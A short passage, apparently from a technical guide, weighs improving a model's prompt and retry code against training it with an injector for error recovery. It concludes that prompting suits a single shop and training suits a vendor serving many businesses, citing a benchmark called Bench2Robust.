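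The prompt may also work better than training, as it did for the smaller model in Bench2Robust. A single shop should therefore try a better prompt and retry code before building an injector. Training makes more financial sense for a company that sells one model to thousands of businesses, because it pays the cost once and can't rely on every customer to write good recovery instructions.
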